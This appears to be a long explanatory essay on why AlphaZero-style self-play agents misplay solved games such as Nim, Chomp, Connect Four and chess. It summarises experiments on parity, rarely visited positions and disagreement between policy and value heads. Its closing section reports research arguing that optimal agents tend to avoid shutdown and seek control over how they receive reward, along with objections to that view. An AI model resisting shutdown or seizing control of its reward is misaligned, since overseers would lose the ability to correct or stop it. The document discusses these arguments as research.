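With heaps of 3, 5 and 6, the player to move loses against perfect play. If that player takes one counter from the heap of five, the heaps become 3, 4 and 6. The last binary column then contains a single 1, and the nim-sum is 1. The opponent's only winning move is to take one counter from the heap of three, which leaves 2, 4 and 6 and a nim-sum of 0.

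So a lost position and a won one can differ by a single counter in any heap. Seeing most of the board isn't enough either. If the heap of six is covered, a player can't tell from the other two heaps who is winning.

### Five, six and seven heaps

Bei Zhou and Søren Riis trained AlphaZero-style agents for Nim in *Impartial Games*, first released in 2022. The paper has since appeared in the journal *Machine Learning*, according to Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* (2026). Their boards start with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. The recurrent network processes the counters one after another and retains information from earlier ones. The agents ran 50 search simulations per move with five heaps, 60 with six and 100 with seven.

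The table shows how the trained networks did without search. The share of lost positions follows from the nim-sum.

| Heaps | Positions | Lost for the player to move | Raw policy | Value head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 10.0% | well above random play | about 90% correct |
| 6 | 46,080 | 7.5% | smaller advantage | just over 60% correct |
| 7 | 645,120 | 6.4% | close to random play | about 50% correct |

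Most Nim positions are won, but Zhou and Riis compare the value head with a coin toss, which would be right half the time. A position is lost when every binary digit of its nim-sum is 0. With five heaps, the heap of up to seven counters makes all eight combinations of the last three digits equally likely, and the remaining digit is 0 in four fifths of positions, so the share of lost positions is $\tfrac18 \times \tfrac45 = \tfrac1{10}$.

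A value head that predicted a win for every position would be right 90% of the time, the same as the trained network. The network may have learned more than that, but its accuracy doesn't show it. With six and seven heaps, the network did much worse than always predicting a win would, unless the 10,000 sampled positions contained similar numbers of wins and losses. Zhou and Riis don't mention balancing the sample. The policy results are easier to interpret because Zhou and Riis compare the network with random play.

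The agents' self-play ratings rose anyway, quickly with five heaps and slowly with six. With seven heaps, the rating levelled off after about 420 training iterations. An agent can evidently get better at beating its earlier versions while its raw policy rarely does better than random play.

### When search never tries the winning move

On the five-heap starting board, the policy assigns 97.9% probability to the winning move, which takes the whole heap of nine. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move takes seven counters from the largest heap, but the policy assigns 97.4% to taking eight.

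Even 4.2 million simulations don't correct this. The published shares imply that the search visited the winning move once in its first 65,536 simulations and about nine times in all. This is close to the invented example in which a move with a probability of 0.01 got no visits because another had 0.99. The value head must also misjudge the position after the winning move. It rates the four moves with the highest probabilities as losing, so one favourable evaluation of that position would have made the search visit the winning move more often.

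With heaps of 1, 3, 3, 5, 4 and 10, the only winning move takes all ten counters, and the four moves that the policy rates highest all lose. The value head also wrongly rates taking nine as good for the player. This time the policy is less certain, with 47.4% on its top-rated move, and the search eventually finds the win. The winning move has 0.3% of the visits after 1,024 simulations, 54% after 65,536 and 99% after 4.2 million. The agent normally had 60 simulations, so it would have missed the win in a game.

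On the seven-heap starting board, the policy is almost uniform and the values are close to zero, which leaves the search without guidance. It finds no winning move in 4.2 million simulations. (The paper lists taking seven from the heap of nine as a winning move, but by the nim-sum the winning move in that heap takes three.)

### A lookup table and a game without parity

Zhou and Riis attribute these failures to parity, or whether a number is odd or even. Every digit of the nim-sum depends on parity. They ran two control experiments with five heaps.

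In one experiment, a lookup table that stores a separate policy and value for each position replaced the network. After 500 iterations, the table's policy was right in about 80% of positions, roughly twice the network's rate. Self-play evidently generates useful move targets that the network fails to learn. But a table can't generalise, and it was still wrong in about one position in five, so self-play is also responsible for some of the errors.

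The other control gives each player their own heaps. The best strategy is then to take one counter at a time, to avoid running out of moves before the opponent. The agent learned this within ten iterations, which shows that the program works. But the same rule applies in every position, so almost any other strategy would be harder to learn. In the one midgame position for which the paper reports move probabilities, each side has eight counters, and the player to move loses whatever they do.

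Zhou and Riis say they aren't trying to prove that AlphaZero-style agents can't master Nim. They didn't test other network types or newer versions of the algorithm, and their search budgets were small.

### Champions and experts

An agent that plays badly in most positions may still win from the starting board. Zhou and Riis call an agent a champion if it gets the best possible result from the starting position against any opponent, and an expert if it chooses a correct move in every position that can arise. The distinction is close to the one between weakly and strongly solving a game.

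Their example is a board with one heap of two counters and 100 heaps of one. The first player wins by taking both counters from the larger heap. Every move after that must take a single counter, so an agent needs to learn only one move to be a champion. An expert must also handle positions in which the heap of two is still there and some of the others have gone, which requires knowing whether the number of remaining single counters, up to 100, is odd or even. The winning move takes both counters from the larger heap if that number is even and one if it is odd.

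A match can't prove that an agent is a champion in this strict sense, because it tests only a few opponents.

### Leela's chess positions

Zhou and Riis also composed a chess position that imitates Nim. On the right side of the board, whoever has to move first loses. The pawns on the left act like two small Nim heaps, and each player tries to make the last pawn move there so that the opponent has to move on the right. Zhou and Riis tested a network from Leela Chess Zero's T60 run, the same run that Haque and colleagues used.

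Leela's raw policy misses this parity win, giving 50.4% to a double pawn step that loses and 20.7% to the winning pawn move c4. The value head ranks the two moves correctly, with −0.63 for the losing move and 0.81 for c4, and the search ranks c4 higher within three nodes.

In another position, from a game against Stockfish 12, Leela failed to find a forced mate in five after searching more than a million nodes. Its policy head gave a rook check a probability of 35.9% and the winning rook move 16.5%, and its value head rated the two about equally. Zhou and Riis call this a blind spot but don't claim that it depends on parity. They picked both positions by hand, so they don't show how often Leela makes such mistakes.

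### Giving the network the previous position

The current Nim position is enough to choose a move, but Riis shows that also knowing the previous position can make the calculation much easier.

Suppose a player has just left the opponent with a nim-sum of 0, and the opponent changes one heap from $a$ to $b$ counters. The new nim-sum is $a \oplus b$, where $\oplus$ is the exclusive-or, regardless of the other heaps. In the example with heaps of 3, 5 and 6, the opponent reduced 5 to 4, and $5 \oplus 4 = 1$. The player looks for a heap whose size gets smaller when exclusive-ored with 1. Only the heap of 3 qualifies, since $3 \oplus 1 = 2$, and taking one counter from it restores the nim-sum to 0.

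The shortcut works only if the previous nim-sum was 0. It doesn't provide the opening move, and after one mistake the agent can no longer rely on it.

Riis tested the idea with 20 heaps of up to 15 counters. The networks learned from 800,000 examples with all the correct moves marked and did not use self-play. In every example, the previous position had a nim-sum of 0.

| Passes through the training data | Current position only | Current and previous position |
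|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 8% | 20.9% |
| 23 | about 8% | 53.8% |
| 45 | about 8% | 87.6% |
| 67 | about 8% | 98.9% |
| 178 | about 8% | over 99.99% |

Such a board has about 150 legal moves, and about ten of them win, so a random legal move would be right roughly 7% of the time. The network that saw only the current position therefore learned almost nothing useful, even with perfect labels.

The other network was slow to learn the last binary digit. After 23 passes it made 46,206 mistakes in 100,000 test positions, and all but two were wrong only in that digit, leaving the heap one counter too large or too small. Zhou and Riis's six-heap agent made the same kind of error when its value head favoured taking nine counters in a position where only taking all ten wins.

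This was a single training run on one board size. It shows that a network can learn the shortcut from correct examples. Riis doesn't claim that an agent would discover it through self-play.

### Chomp on square and rectangular boards

Chomp is another impartial game, played on a grid of squares. A player picks a square and removes it along with every square that is neither above it nor to its left. The top left square is poisoned, and whoever has to take it loses.

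In Chomp, the first player can win on every board with more than one square. If removing only the bottom right square wins, the first player does that. Otherwise the opponent has a winning reply, and the first player could have opened with that move instead, because every move also removes the bottom right square. As in Hex, the proof doesn't show which move wins.

On a square Chomp board, the first player has an easy winning move, which is to take the square diagonally next to the poisoned one. This leaves a single row and column of equal length. Whenever the opponent shortens one, the first player shortens the other to match. This is Nim with two equal heaps. Kong and colleagues publish one 9×9 game and one 10×10 game in which their standard AlphaZero agent plays both sides, and the first player follows this strategy without a mistake. The strategy is simpler than the one for general Nim,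 because with two heaps a player only has to keep them equal.

On boards with unequal sides, copying the opponent's moves doesn't work from the start. The researchers tested three versions of the agent the same way as in Connect Four: the standard one, one that received the three most recent positions as input, and one that also trained on a solver's best moves. The table counts only won positions. In Chomp, the solver rates all winning moves equally, however long the win takes, so every miss turns a win into a loss.

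| Board | Agent | Correct moves in 60 games | Games without a mistake | Correct in sampled positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9×10 | Standard | 487 of 800 (60.9%) | 0 | 17 of 34 |
| 9×10 | Three recent positions | 272 of 563 (48.3%) | 0 | 6 of 34 |
| 9×10 | Solver labels | 1,065 of 1,123 (94.8%) | 34 | 34 of 34 |
| 10×11 | Standard | 484 of 1,021 (47.4%) | 0 | 14 of 35 |
| 10×11 | Three recent positions | 317 of 685 (46.3%) | 0 | 10 of 35 |
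| 10×11 | Solver labels | 793 of 793 (100%) | 60 | 29 of 35 |

The standard agent's first move turned a winning position into a losing one in every game. Finding the winning first move is much harder in Chomp than in Connect Four, where one column in seven wins. On a 10×11 board, one square in 109 wins, not counting the poisoned square.

The agent plays better once the board is small. In the published 10×11 game, it gets the first three decisions wrong and the next ten right. Six of those ten come when only one row and one column remain and copying works again.

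Giving the agent previous positions didn't help in Chomp, and on the 9×10 board the agent that received them did clearly worse. Kong and colleagues explain that a Chomp move changes a whole region of the board, so comparing two positions doesn't reveal a simple quantity as it does in Nim. The agent's first move also left the opponent a won position, so at least at the start it didn't meet the condition that the Nim shortcut requires. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether previous positions would help a self-play agent in Nim.

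With solver labels, the 10×11 agent behaves like a champion but not an expert. It plays full games without a mistake but misses some wins in positions reached by random moves. If the sampled positions are representative, its true success rate in such positions is probably between 67% and 92%. The 60 games are also weaker evidence than they look, because the agent played both sides. A different opponent might have led the game into positions it misplays.

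The pattern is reversed on the 9×10 board, where there were mistakes in 26 of 60 games but none in 34 sampled positions. A sample that small could contain no mistakes even if the error rate were 8%.

### Is parity impossible to represent, or hard to learn?

Riis proves that some networks can't play Nim perfectly on boards of every size, however long they train. The proof uses boards with one heap of two and many heaps of zero or one, like those in the champion example. To choose the winning move on these boards, a player must determine whether the number of single counters is odd. A circuit with a fixed number of layers of AND, OR and NOT gates can't do this for arbitrarily long inputs unless it becomes impractically large. Riis shows that the same limit applies to networks in which a fixed number of active inputs is enough to switch on any unit, however many inputs the unit has.

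Ordinary networks don't have that restriction. If $k$ is the number of ones in the input, and a bracket is worth 1 when the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise, then

$$\text{parity} = [k \ge 1] - [k \ge 2] + [k \ge 3] - \dots$$

For $k = 3$ this gives $1 - 1 + 1 = 1$, which means odd. A network needs one counting unit for each bracket, so 20 heaps of up to 15 counters require about 80 units for the four digits of the nim-sum. Riis's networks had 256 units in each hidden layer, though they also had to turn the nim-sum into a move. A recurrent network can compute the nim-sum even more easily by updating a running total as it reads each heap, which is partly why Zhou and Riis chose one.

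The first version of Riis's *Mastering NIM and Impartial Games with Weak Neural Networks* (2024) presents its theory as an explanation of the earlier experiments by Riis and Zhou. The current version instead says that explaining why ordinary networks fail will require separate experiments.

A weak signal from self-play fits the Chomp results better. The agent with solver labels had the same kind of network and the same search as the standard agent, so the standard agent's failure in full games can't be due to a limit on what its network can represent. As in Connect Four, the results of its own games were misleading. In the published 9×10 game, the first player had a won position on five turns but lost.

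But poor self-play data can't explain Riis's result with 20 heaps. The network given only the current position was trained on 800,000 correct examples and still did little better than chance. The likely reason is that learning part of the parity rule doesn't improve predictions. If a network accounts for 19 heaps, and the last is equally likely to have an odd or even number of counters, it still can't predict any better whether the total is odd. Training works by small improvements, and here there may be none until the network has learned nearly the whole rule.

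Self-play makes this worse. Zhou and Riis cite their own earlier experiments, in which a modest share of wrong labels reduced a network to guessing the parity of moderately long inputs. An agent that plays badly produces many wrong labels and can't improve much until they become more accurate. The evidence suggests that networks can represent Nim's winning rule but rarely learn it from examples of single positions.

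One could test this by training the seven-heap agent with solver labels, as Kong and colleagues did in Chomp. The nim-sum gives the correct moves for all 645,120 positions with very little computation. If the agent then played well, poor self-play data would be the main cause of its earlier failure. If it still failed, the cause would be difficulty learning the rule.

### How much of this applies to chess and Connect Four

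Zhou and Riis argue that their findings extend to all impartial games, because every position in such a game is equivalent to a Nim heap. That equivalence doesn't make the games equally hard to learn. An agent may be able to play a game well without adding up many independent parts, and Riis points out that not every impartial game contains a difficult parity problem. Rectangular Chomp has no known simple rule, so an agent that plays it badly hasn't necessarily failed to learn parity.

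A partial view of a large Nim board may reveal almost nothing about who is winning, which is a more fundamental difference from chess and Connect Four. In chess, an extra queen on the visible half of the board is evidence about who is winning, and a network can improve by learning such signs one at a time.

Counting still matters in some positions. In Connect Four, a player who runs out of safe columns must play beneath an opponent's threat, and the number of empty cells helps decide which player that is. In chess, a player in zugzwang may lose only because every move makes the position worse. KataGo's trouble with corridors is related, because the order of moves determines who gets the last point.

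Tablebases could help measure how much mutual zugzwangs, positions where each player would rather have the other move, contribute to Leela's mistakes. For any endgame position without a check, one can look up the result with either side to move and see whether it is a mutual zugzwang. One could then compare Leela's error rate just before these positions with its rate in other positions of similar decision depth.

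## Why self-play leaves some positions badly learned

Value iteration repeatedly applies the rule for game-theoretic values to every position, and it reaches perfect play in at most as many rounds as there are plies in the longest game. AlphaZero's training is similar but doesn't meet the conditions that guarantee this result.

### What the guarantee requires

In Connect Four, the first round gives exact values to all positions in which every move ends the game. The second does the same for positions at most two plies from the end, and after 42 rounds the empty board has its exact value too. This works only if the program updates every position. If it skips one, that position keeps its old guess, which later rounds can pass back to earlier positions.

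Self-play trains the network only on positions from the agent's own games. Boige and colleagues point out that a narrow selection of positions may miss important ones, while a broad but uninformed selection may waste most of the training on irrelevant ones. AlphaZero-style agents usually choose some early moves in a training game at random, in proportion to their search visits, and then always play the move with the most visits. If the search underrates a winning move late in the game, the agent never plays it, so training never includes the positions that would correct the error. Even early in the game, a move with 1% of the visits is played only once in a hundred games, and a line that needs three such moves occurs once in a million.

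Value iteration also requires exact storage. In a table, the program can correct one value without changing the others, but a network's values all depend on the same parameters. Suppose the network adds an error of at most $\varepsilon$ to any position in each round. Taking the maximum over moves never enlarges the worst error, so after $h$ rounds no value is off by more than $h\varepsilon$. An agent that looks one ply ahead is certain to avoid mistakes if every value is off by less than 0.5, because different results are at least 1 apart. For 42 rounds, this requires

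$$\varepsilon < \frac{0.5}{42} \approx 0.012$$

in every position. Training controls only the average error. A position that makes up a millionth of the training data can have a value that is off by 2, the largest possible error, and add just 0.000004 to the average squared error.

The third condition is correct training targets. Value iteration scores a position by its best move, while AlphaZero scores it by the result of the game that followed, which may reflect later mistakes. In Connect Four, Kong and colleagues' standard agent repeatedly gave up winning positions in self-play. The targets also change as the agent changes. In the same study, the training losses fell quickly, then kept oscillating, with sharp spikes in the value loss. Kong and colleagues suggest this happened because the network was trained to match search results from a set of positions that kept changing.

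A shared blind spot can make this worse. *Learning to Play* (2026) calls the training of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, triply recursive because the program uses its own play to improve from one version to the next, to generate games, and to predict the opponent's replies during search. If both sides overlook the same reply, the opponent won't punish the mistake that allows it, and the result of the game can make the mistake look like a good move.

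### What the convergence proofs assume

Some methods related to AlphaZero provably reach or approach perfect play, but under conditions that AlphaZero's usual training doesn't meet. *A New Policy Iteration Algorithm For Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2023) presents an algorithm with look-ahead that converges exponentially fast to optimal play, and notes that very large games require approximate values instead. *On The Convergence Of Policy Iteration-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lets the program estimate values from simulated play, as AlphaZero does, and proves convergence if the program looks far enough ahead.

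*On Reinforcement Learning for Turn-based Zero-sum Markov Games* (2020) combines tree search with learning from examples. Its guarantee requires the sampled positions to be representative of all positions, and its nearest-neighbour method estimates a position's value from the most similar examples. In Nim, a won and a lost position can differ by a single counter, so a representative sample might have to include nearly every position.

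The convergence result in *Simultaneous AlphaZero* (2025), for games in which both players move at once, assumes that the program draws a fresh, independent sample of positions in each round. Self-play instead produces long runs of closely related positions. The result also bounds only an average error, because a bound on the worst error would be too loose to be useful, so it can't rule out large errors in rare positions.

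The search is also no longer guaranteed to find the best move. *Deep Hedging Under Non-Convexity* (2025), a paper on financial risk, notes that an older form of MCTS converges to the best move with enough simulations, but that adding neural networks removes this guarantee.

### How often each position occurs

Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, counted how often each position appeared when small AlphaZero agents played Connect Four, Pentago, Oware and Checkers. The agents used networks with three hidden layers of varying width and searched with 300 simulations per move.

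When the researchers ranked the positions from most to least common, the frequency $S$ of the position at rank $n$ roughly followed a power law:

$$S(n) \propto \frac{1}{n^{\alpha}}$$

Word frequencies in natural language follow the same kind of law, called Zipf's law. The exponent $\alpha$ was between about 0.8 and 1.0 and varied little between agents trained on the same game.

The game's branching explains most of why a position's frequency falls as its rank increases, when positions are ranked from most to least frequent. Consider an imaginary game with seven equally likely moves per turn, in which no two sequences of moves lead to the same position. After one ply there are 7 positions, each occurring in one game out of 7. After two plies there are 49, each occurring in one game out of 49. Each further ply multiplies the number of positions by seven and divides the frequency of each by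 seven, so frequency falls roughly in inverse proportion to rank. The curve for this imaginary game has steps, but in Connect Four and Pentago even random play smooths them out.

If a million positions followed this law with $\alpha = 1$, the 1,000 most common would account for 52% of all visits, the top 10,000 for 68% and the top 100,000 for 84%. An agent that learned positions strictly in order of frequency would have to learn ten times as many to cover each additional 16% of visits.

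Neumann and Gros then measured the squared error of the value head in Connect Four against both exact results from Pons's solver and the results of the agents' own games. By both measures, the error tended to increase with rank, and larger networks had smaller errors. Difficulty for a conventional program doesn't explain the trend, because the rarer positions tend to come later in the game, and the time the solver needs falls exponentially with rank.

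The agents apparently learn common positions best, even though those are the hardest to calculate. But in Connect Four, rare positions are also late ones, so this measurement alone can't separate the effect of rarity from that of game stage. The error also rose gradually with rank. If the network learned each position separately, one would expect a jump at the rank where its capacity ran out, so what it learns about one position probably carries over to similar ones.

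A large value error doesn't always cause a mistake, especially late in a game, when search can reach the end. In the chess endgame of queen against rook, Leela Chess Zero's raw policy erred most often at depths with few positions, but this pattern disappeared with 400 search simulations.

Frequent practice doesn't guarantee a good move either. The empty board occurs in every game that starts from the beginning, yet Kong and colleagues' standard agent often got its opening move wrong. The position is too common for rarity to be the cause, but misleading game results can explain the failure.

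### From position frequency to the benefit of larger networks

The performance of neural networks often improves as a power law in their size. Michaud and colleagues proposed an explanation for language models in 2023, which Neumann and Gros apply to AlphaZero. It assumes that a network learns separate tasks in order of frequency and that each task takes up the same amount of capacity. A network with $N$ parameters can then learn a number of tasks $n$ proportional to $N$. The remaining loss comes from the tasks it hasn't learned:

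$$\sum_{k>n} \frac{1}{k^{\alpha}} \approx \frac{n^{1-\alpha}}{\alpha-1} \propto N^{-(\alpha-1)}$$

The exponent for frequency determines the exponent for size. With $\alpha = 1.5$, for example, a network four times as large would have half the remaining loss.

The formula works only if $\alpha$ is greater than 1, because otherwise the sum is infinite. In the training games $\alpha$ was mostly 1 or less, so the formula can't hold in this form if every position counts as a task. Nobody knows how to identify the tasks, so Neumann and Gros use positions only as a stand-in and test whether the two exponents change together.

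To do this, they varied the temperature $T$ at which trained agents chose their moves. An agent plays each move with probability proportional to its visit count raised to the power $1/T$. If two moves have 60% and 40% of the visits, the agent plays the more visited one 60% of the time at $T = 1$, 69% at $T = 0.5$ and 98% at $T = 0.1$. At low temperatures the agents repeat the same few games, and rare positions become even rarer compared with common ones.

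In Connect Four, the frequency exponent for rare positions and the exponent linking playing strength to network size changed together, but the relation was not the straight line that the theory predicts.

Temperature could also have affected strength by making the agents play worse, so Neumann and Gros used the solver to check. For each position that wasn't already lost, they added up the probabilities of all moves that kept the best possible result. This total stayed constant up to a temperature of about 0.5 and fell at higher temperatures. They measured the relation between the exponents below 0.5 and concluded that the change in position frequencies caused the change in scaling.

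This is good evidence that a larger network's advantage depends on which positions come up in its matches. It doesn't show that rarity during training causes value errors, because the researchers changed the temperature only after training. At the lowest temperatures, 75% to 90% of all positions visited also came from a few popular games, so the influence of rare positions on the ratings is unclear.

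A better test would change how often positions appear in the training data. Ruoss and colleagues did this in 2024 with networks trained on annotated human chess games rather than self-play. Neumann and Gros report that these networks solved puzzles better when each position was equally likely to appear in training than when common positions appeared more often.

### When larger networks played worse

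In Oware and Checkers, ratings rose with network size up to a point and then fell. Agents trained with other settings achieved higher ratings in Oware, so in that game, at least, ratings didn't stop rising because the agents had reached perfect play.

Checkers and Oware both remove pieces from the board, so the number of possible positions grows at first and then shrinks. Two opposing kings on a Checkers board can stand in only 992 ways, and many games pass through these positions, so some late positions are among the most common. In Oware, the 100 most common positions are all from the opening, but from about rank 164 on, more than 80% are from the endgame. At that rank, the value error jumps by up to a factor of ten for all but the largest networks.

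Larger Oware networks predicted the results of endgames better but openings worse. The largest network's error on openings fell early in training and later rose. This would explain the larger networks' lower ratings, since even a poor network can play simple endgames well with search, while good opening play depends much more on what the network has learned.

Neumann and Gros suggest that the network forgets openings because the results of those positions change as the agent improves, while the results of late positions stay much the same. Changing training targets can leave parts of a network permanently inactive. A large network might then retain the many endgames it has learned but lack the capacity to relearn the openings. They didn't test this mechanism directly. They report that removing the late turns from the training data doesn't solve the problem, so the number of endgame positions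 can't be the whole explanation.

For Oware, error was measured against the results of the agents' own games, so a low error shows that a network predicts these games well, even if both players make mistakes. Oware is a version of Awari, which Romein and Bal solved in 2002. A database of exact values, adjusted for any rule differences, could show whether the larger networks' predictions also moved further from those values.

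### Starting training games from stored positions

Training games could start from the positions that self-play rarely reaches. Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, tested this idea with a method called Go-Exploit. It keeps an archive of earlier positions and starts some training games from a randomly chosen one, and the rest from the empty board. Otherwise, training works as in AlphaZero.

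Two of the four versions store positions that occurred in self-play games, and the other two store positions that the search examined, even if no game reached them.

Starting later makes the games shorter, which improves the training targets. AlphaZero labels every position in a game with the same result, so a mistake at ply 38 of a 40-ply game can give all the earlier positions a wrong label. If the game starts at ply 30, the same mistake affects far fewer positions. The agent also finishes more games with the same amount of play, so it gets more independent results.

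Trudeau and Bowling trained each version 30 times in Connect Four and 9×9 Go. The table gives the range across the four versions.

| Measure | Connect Four | 9×9 Go |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate against AlphaZero after 300 training steps | 48–58% | 75–80% |
| Win rate at the end of training | 59–64% | 64–67% |
| Games per training step, AlphaZero | 147 | 75 |
| Games per training step, Go-Exploit | over 323 | over 147 |
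| Value loss on positions from games, AlphaZero | 0.196 | 0.293 |
| Value loss on positions from games, Go-Exploit | 0.151–0.170 | 0.214–0.241 |
| Value loss on positions from the search, AlphaZero | 0.161 | 0.244 |
| Value loss on positions from the search, Go-Exploit | 0.108–0.136 | 0.165–0.179 |

Go-Exploit reached more distinct positions than AlphaZero overall, especially late in the game, but fewer near the start. In Connect Four, AlphaZero chose moves at random only in the first ten plies, and the number of distinct positions it reached at each depth levelled off or fell after that.

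The value losses in the table measure how far the agent's predictions are from the results of its own games. An agent that always misplays a won position in the same way can predict its defeat perfectly, even though the position's true value is a win. Go-Exploit's lower value losses therefore do not prove that its values are closer to the game-theoretic ones. In Connect Four, a solver could test this by providing the true values for comparison.

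With other settings, AlphaZero eventually matched Go-Exploit's win rate in Connect Four, but it took longer. The study therefore doesn't show that AlphaZero's maximum strength is lower.

The archive also leaves gaps because it contains only positions that the agent has played or searched. It therefore leaves out a winning move that the search never tries, as happened in Nim. The archive can also hold several copies of the same position, which makes common positions more likely to become starting points. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) criticises Go-Exploit for treating all stored positions equally, and argues for prioritising those from which the agent can learn more.

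### When the policy and value heads disagree

Nothing in AlphaZero's training loss requires the policy and value heads to agree, so each can be wrong in different positions.

In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, Grupen and colleagues found that the value head in tic-tac-toe was least accurate in positions the agent had rarely or never visited during training. About 4% of all legal positions had a squared error above 3, meaning the network confidently predicted the wrong winner. That share fell to almost zero when the agent started its training games from random positions. This supports the idea that poor coverage causes value errors, at least in a game small enough for an agent to visit every position many times.

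Grupen and colleagues also changed the training so that the agent chose some moves using its value head instead of its search. For each position, the program also added the mirrored or rotated copy whose value differed most from the original. The share of large errors fell to 0.6%.

In Connect Four, researchers looked for bad predictions by forcing the agent to play its least favoured moves in 100,000 games. They found 52,768 late positions where the prediction's squared error was above 1. The average squared error on these positions was 2.36, and a new training method reduced it to 1.29. Part of this improvement may come from the selection, because the positions were chosen for the first network's errors and any differently trained network would probably do better on them.

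Their measure of disagreement also has a flaw. It converts the values after each move into probabilities, with each move weighted by $e^{v}$, then calculates how far the policy is from these probabilities. Suppose one of seven moves wins and the other six lose. With perfect values, the winning move gets

$$\frac{e^{1}}{e^{1} + 6e^{-1}} \approx 0.55$$

A policy that gives this move a probability of 1 is also perfect, but its disagreement under this measure is $-\ln 0.55 \approx 0.6$. The average disagreement for the selected Connect Four positions was 0.975, and part of that may come from policies being confident rather than contradictory.

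In tic-tac-toe, Grupen and colleagues often found a correct policy alongside a wrong value. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied the reverse in a newer, 15-layer Leela Chess Zero network. Leela is far stronger than the tic-tac-toe and Connect Four agents, but the study mainly tested its raw policy, which was rated about 2,100 to 2,300 on Lichess, well below superhuman level.

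The researchers calculated which move the policy would choose if the network stopped after each layer. In some puzzles, the policy's top move was the solution at an intermediate layer but a different move at the final output. They collected 8,648 of these, which they call forgotten puzzles. In 97% of them, the value head rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the chosen move. About 46% of the solutions ended in checkmate.

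Most of the solutions involve a sacrifice, but the network usually chose a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safe play overrides the solution. To test this, they shifted the network's internal activity to put less weight on the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that it had missed before but failed on 129 that it had solved.

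The search that produces Leela's training targets gave the most visits to the correct move in 99.4% of the forgotten puzzles. The policy would therefore have learned the solutions if these positions had come up in training, but they probably never did. Leela seems to have learned a habit that works in its usual games and applied it in positions where the habit fails.

These figures don't measure how often Leela's two heads disagree in ordinary positions. The researchers selected puzzles in which the policy head got a move wrong but got the later moves right, and this selection makes the value head more likely to be correct. For most of the puzzles, no tablebase can confirm the best move, although anyone can verify the checkmates.

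Using a single network output for both tasks doesn't seem to help. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* reports that this worked much worse than separate outputs in 9×9 Go, though the algorithm was not AlphaZero but one that learns a value for each move.

### Optimal play and what an agent pursues

Some arguments about the risks of advanced AI assume an agent that behaves optimally for its reward, the score used in training. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues proved that in many environments, the optimal behaviour for most possible rewards is to keep options open, for example by avoiding shutdown. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Cohen, Hutter and Osborne make the related assumption that an advanced agent plans to maximise its reward, and argue that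 under certain conditions it would try to take control of how it receives that reward.

Turner later rejected the idea that training by reward normally produces an agent that seeks reward. In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), he argues that reward strengthens whatever processes led to it, and these may have other aims or none. The measurements in solved games support part of this objection, because they show that agents trained to win can still play far from optimally even when the reward is simple and exact.

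In self-play, an agent trains against a copy of itself. If the copy fails to exploit a mistake that a perfect player would exploit, the agent loses no reward for making it. A solver measures how well the agent would do against a perfect opponent, which the agent never faces in training.

Showing that an agent isn't optimal also doesn't refute every argument about power. Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (2022), reach similar conclusions for many agents that don't act optimally.

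An error rate is even weaker evidence of what an agent pursues. One agent might look for a win but misjudge some positions, while another follows habits that usually lead to a win, and both could make mistakes in 2% of positions. Telling them apart requires looking at which mistakes they make and what corrects them. The forgotten puzzles are more informative because Leela's training target and value head both favour the correct move, and reducing the weight on safety often restores it. Even so, the full program finds many of these moves with enough search, so a habit of the raw policy needn't determine what the whole system does.

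A perfect score wouldn't settle the question either, because an agent can play full games without a mistake and still misplay other positions. Kong and colleagues' Chomp agent, trained on solver labels, did this. None of these games can test whether an agent would interfere with its reward, because no legal move changes how the game is scored.
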